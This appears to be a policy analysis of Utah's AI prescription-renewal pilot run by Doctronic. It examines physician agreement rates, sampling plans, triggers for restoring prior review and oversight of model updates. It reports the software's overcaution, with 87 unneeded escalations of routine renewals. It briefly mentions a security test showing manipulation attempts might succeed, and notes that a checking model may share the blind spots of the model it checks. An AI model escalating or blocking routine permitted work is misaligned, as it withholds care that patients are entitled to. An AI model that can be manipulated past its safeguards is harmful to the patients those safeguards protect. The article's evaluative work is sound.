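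The 87 unneeded escalations took up patients' time, and they might be fairly easy to reduce by making the software less cautious. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to see it reduced. That is the right order of priorities while physicians still want more information about one in eleven of the renewals the software recommends.

An outside security test found that people who tried to manipulate the system might succeed, but the Office concluded that its safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

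The 91 per cent is well below the figure the state had previously cited, which Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports as agreement in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure probably comes from a study co-written by Doctronic's founders and described in the company's proposal. The study compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases, but their leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, so the study was a poor guide to how physicians would judge renewals, and the drop to 91 per cent doesn't mean the software got worse.

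### Why 91 per cent became 97

Doctronic has reported 97 per cent agreement with human doctors, counting a renewal as agreed if either of two reviewers approved it. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not been ready to approve, and usually disagreed with the first. If the second physician sided with the software in six of every nine such cases, the agreement rate would rise from 91 to 97 per cent.

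Reviewing only the disputed renewals can't lower the rate. The software gets a second chance after each rejection, but nobody gives its approvals a second look. Suppose the second physicians were exactly as strict as the first and reviewed every renewal. For every six rejected renewals they approved, they would also reject six that the first physician had approved. The same 100 renewals would then support three different headlines:

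| What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| At least one of two physicians approves | 97% |
| One physician, reviewing alone, approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | 85% |

The middle figure is the best estimate of what a typical reviewer would do. The top figure is useful mainly for working out the share of renewals that neither physician would approve, which is 3 per cent.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, also claims that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This fits the example above fairly well, where two physicians would reach the same decision 88 per cent of the time (85 per cent both approving, 3 per cent both rejecting). But two physicians who each approved 91 per cent of renewals at random would agree about 84 per cent of the time. If the real figures are similar, the reviewers didn't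 share a clear standard for when a renewal needs more information, and matching their level of agreement is not much of an achievement. Written rules for each medicine, such as how recent a thyroid test must be, would give both the software and the reviewers a clearer standard.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the decisions correct. Suppose the software recommends renewing levothyroxine, one physician asks for a thyroid test, and a second approves the renewal without it. Under the either-reviewer method, this counts as a success for the software. But if the test would have shown that the dose was too high, the first physician was right and the software was wrong.

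The state could obtain the missing test results for the disputed renewals and check how many would have changed the decision. It should do the same for a random sample of renewals that everyone approved, because errors there would never appear as disagreements. At 65 disputed renewals per 1,000 cases, the extra tests wouldn't cost much.

### January to September

Doctronic reported a longer set of figures to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the broadcaster KUER published them on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The reviewed renewals included 13 with safety concerns where both physicians disagreed with the software.

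"Completed by the AI" may describe requests that the software took as far as recommending a renewal, which a physician then reviewed. The Associated Press reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

On that reading, a large share of requests never reached a decision. If the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of decided cases, as in the first five months, fewer than 600 renewals would imply at most about 830 decisions. Nearly 1,500 requests would have ended without one. Patients may have asked for a medicine that wasn't on the formulary, failed the identity check or given up on photographing a label. Some may have run out of medicine as a result, so the state should ask Doctronic to publish where requests stop and follow up a sample of the patients.

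The 13 disputed renewals are hard to turn into a rate, because Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number that physicians reviewed. They are 0.6 per cent of all 2,317 requests, but at least 2.2 per cent of the renewals that the AI completed. The second calculation is more plausible, because the 97 per cent figure implies that neither physician approved 3 per cent of renewals. At that rate, 13 cases would correspond to about 430 reviewed renewals, which is consistent with fewer than 600 completed renewals.

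A rate of 2 or 3 per cent would be tolerable while physicians check every renewal first. At 10,000 unsupervised renewals a month, the same rate would let through 200 to 300 that two physicians would have stopped. The physicians may be wrong about some of those, but relaxing review before investigating each of the 13 would be hard to justify.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. But even if all of the roughly 600 patients had received their renewals and been followed closely, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent. Physicians also reviewed these renewals in advance, and may have prevented harm that the software would have caused.

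Doctronic supplied all these figures. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state is now using ten volunteer clinicians, instead of an official auditor, to review them. Volunteers can do this well if they choose the cases at random and read the full conversations, but if Doctronic chooses the cases, they can check only what the company shows them.

The pilot's benefits are even less certain. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of them because most of the relevant measurements were scheduled for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Measuring safety first protects patients at the start, but the state could end up deciding whether to relax review without knowing how many patients the service had kept from running out of medicine.

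### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each refill needs a clinical assessment, asked that people with medical backgrounds review every proposal before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

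The Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the design and that it included many of their suggestions. The department denied having any interest in Doctronic's financial success. It also said that the software would have to be shown to be consistently safe in each phase before moving to the next, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it was not.

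Suspending the pilot while physicians approved every renewal would have prevented very few unsafe releases, but the reply doesn't settle what happens once they stop approving each one. The state promised to act "if safety benchmarks are not met", but the agreement sets no pass marks, so nobody outside the Office can tell whether Doctronic has met them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that physicians would remain involved throughout, though in phase three that could mean reading one renewal in 20.

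The two sides also draw different lessons from the early results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, said Doctronic was overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Alan Smith, the board's chair, pointed to blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Both could be right, because the software could escalate too many decisions about antihistamines and too few about blood thinners, and a single agreement rate for the whole formulary would not show the difference.

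The state has invited the board to look at agreement and escalation rates as they arrive, and Schedule B already requires the benchmark results to be shared with the board. The board could do more good by helping to write the pass marks before it sees the next set of results. Its members would then have to say what evidence would satisfy them, and the state would have to explain any decision to proceed without that evidence.

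### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, before it had finished checking Doctronic's figures. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the software in all three could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review.

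Nolla Health's acne service is the largest step because the software makes the first choice of treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review and a price starting at $4.99 a month. Because the pilot is limited to creams and similar treatments, 250 cases would provide far more evidence about each medicine than they do for Doctronic. With five products, each would average 50 cases.

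However, the results will be harder to interpret than those for renewals, because a reviewer has to decide whether the patient has acne as well as whether the cream is suitable. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne creams irritate it. If two physicians see the same unclear photographs as the software, all three may make the same mistake. Some patients should see a dermatologist in person soon after the software's decision, whether or not the reviewers approved it.

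The state also announced outside evaluators for the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). This is better than letting companies report on themselves. The evaluators will be most useful if they collect the outcome data as well as check the companies' calculations.

More pilots also mean more chances for weak software to pass by luck. In its presentation, the State of Utah asks the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. If ten of those products each had a true agreement rate of 97 per cent and took a 250-case test with Legion's first pass mark, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one would pass. Larger samples, or a second test with new cases, would reduce that risk.

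### How much to sample

Sampling a fixed percentage works badly for a small service. Doctronic's software completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 65 a month, so a 5 per cent sample would be about three cases a month. The table shows how likely such a sample is to include at least one error if 3 per cent of renewals are wrong.

| Renewals a month | Cases in a 5% sample | Chance of including at least one error |
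|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 500 | Over 99% |

Requiring a minimum number of reviewed cases protects patients better. Physicians need to review about 100 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects 3 per cent of cases. A service with fewer than 100 renewals a month should keep reviewing them all. At five minutes each, 65 renewals would take a physician about five hours a month.

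Larger services should review a larger share of renewals where a mistake would do more harm. A reasonable start would be to review every renewal of a blood thinner, a quarter of those for medicines that need blood tests and 5 per cent of those for antihistamines. Doctronic's proposal also has a language model check every conversation. These checks could help choose additional cases for physicians, but some of the sample must remain random because the checking model may miss the same problems as the one it checks.

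Reviewers should also phone some patients a few weeks later to ask about side effects, hospital visits and whether another clinician has changed the medicine. A physician can't learn this from the original conversation.

### When to bring prior review back

Doctronic's agreement does not specify any result that would automatically return the software to an earlier phase. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the Office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also cancel the agreement at any time. But people deciding under pressure, with thousands of patients relying on a service, may wait too long, so it is safer to agree beforehand on which results would trigger a return to an earlier phase.

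| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A death, hospital stay or permanent injury that a renewal may have caused | Prior review for that medicine and similar ones until an outside clinician has investigated |
| The software ignores a hard stop or renews a medicine for the wrong person | No autonomous release of any medicine until engineers have found and fixed the fault |
| Four or more serious disagreements in a monthly sample of 100 | Prior review for the medicines involved |
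| Reviewers catch fewer than 70 per cent of planted errors | A second review of recent cases, and no further relaxation |

The third trigger is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If serious disagreements normally affect 1 per cent of cases, the sample will contain four or more by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the trigger has about a 75 per cent chance of being met in the first month and a 93 per cent chance within two. Lowering the threshold to three would catch problems sooner but cause about four times as many false alarms.

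A company can bring back prior review only if it has enough physicians available. At five minutes a case, sampling 5 per cent of 10,000 monthly renewals takes about 42 hours, while reviewing all of them takes 833. A company with only enough physicians for sampling would suddenly need about five more working full-time. It should arrange backup reviewers in advance and practise the change once or twice a year. Otherwise, bringing back prior review could leave stable patients without their medicine, which would give the company a strong argument for never doing it.

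When the software returns to an earlier phase, its case count should restart at zero, because the cases it handled before the fault was found are poor evidence that the repaired version is safe.

### Model updates and new medicines

An update can undermine the evidence from earlier phases even when nothing has gone wrong. Doctronic says in its proposal that it will regularly change its guidelines and safety settings and use clinical outcomes to train the AI. The version that physicians checked in phase one may therefore be very different from the one that releases renewals in phase three. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, on a related danger, "scope creep", in which vendors may make significant changes to an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah lists Mello among its advisers on health care AI, so the criticism should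 at least reach the people running the programme.

Each renewal record should name the exact version of the software, including the underlying language model if another company supplies it. Before an update goes live, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same past requests. If they differ on 2 per cent of 5,000 requests, physicians have to read only 100 cases to see whether the new version is better. The test should also include every renewal that physicians have stopped, starting with the 13 from Utah. If the new version releases one of these renewals that the old version correctly escalated, the update shouldn't go live.

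This comparison can miss changes in the interview itself, because a new version may ask different questions and get different answers. An update that alters the conversation should therefore go through a short period of prior review with real patients. Any change meant to reduce unneeded escalations should too, even if the code change is small.

New medicines also need their own count. Sixty renewals without a serious error would show that the rate of such errors is probably below 5 per cent, which might be enough for a steroid nasal spray. Showing that it is probably below 1 per cent, a more suitable standard for a blood thinner, would take 300. A medicine that patients request five times a month would take a year to reach even 60, so it would stay under prior review throughout a 12-month pilot. Reviewing those requests would take a physician less than half an hour a month.
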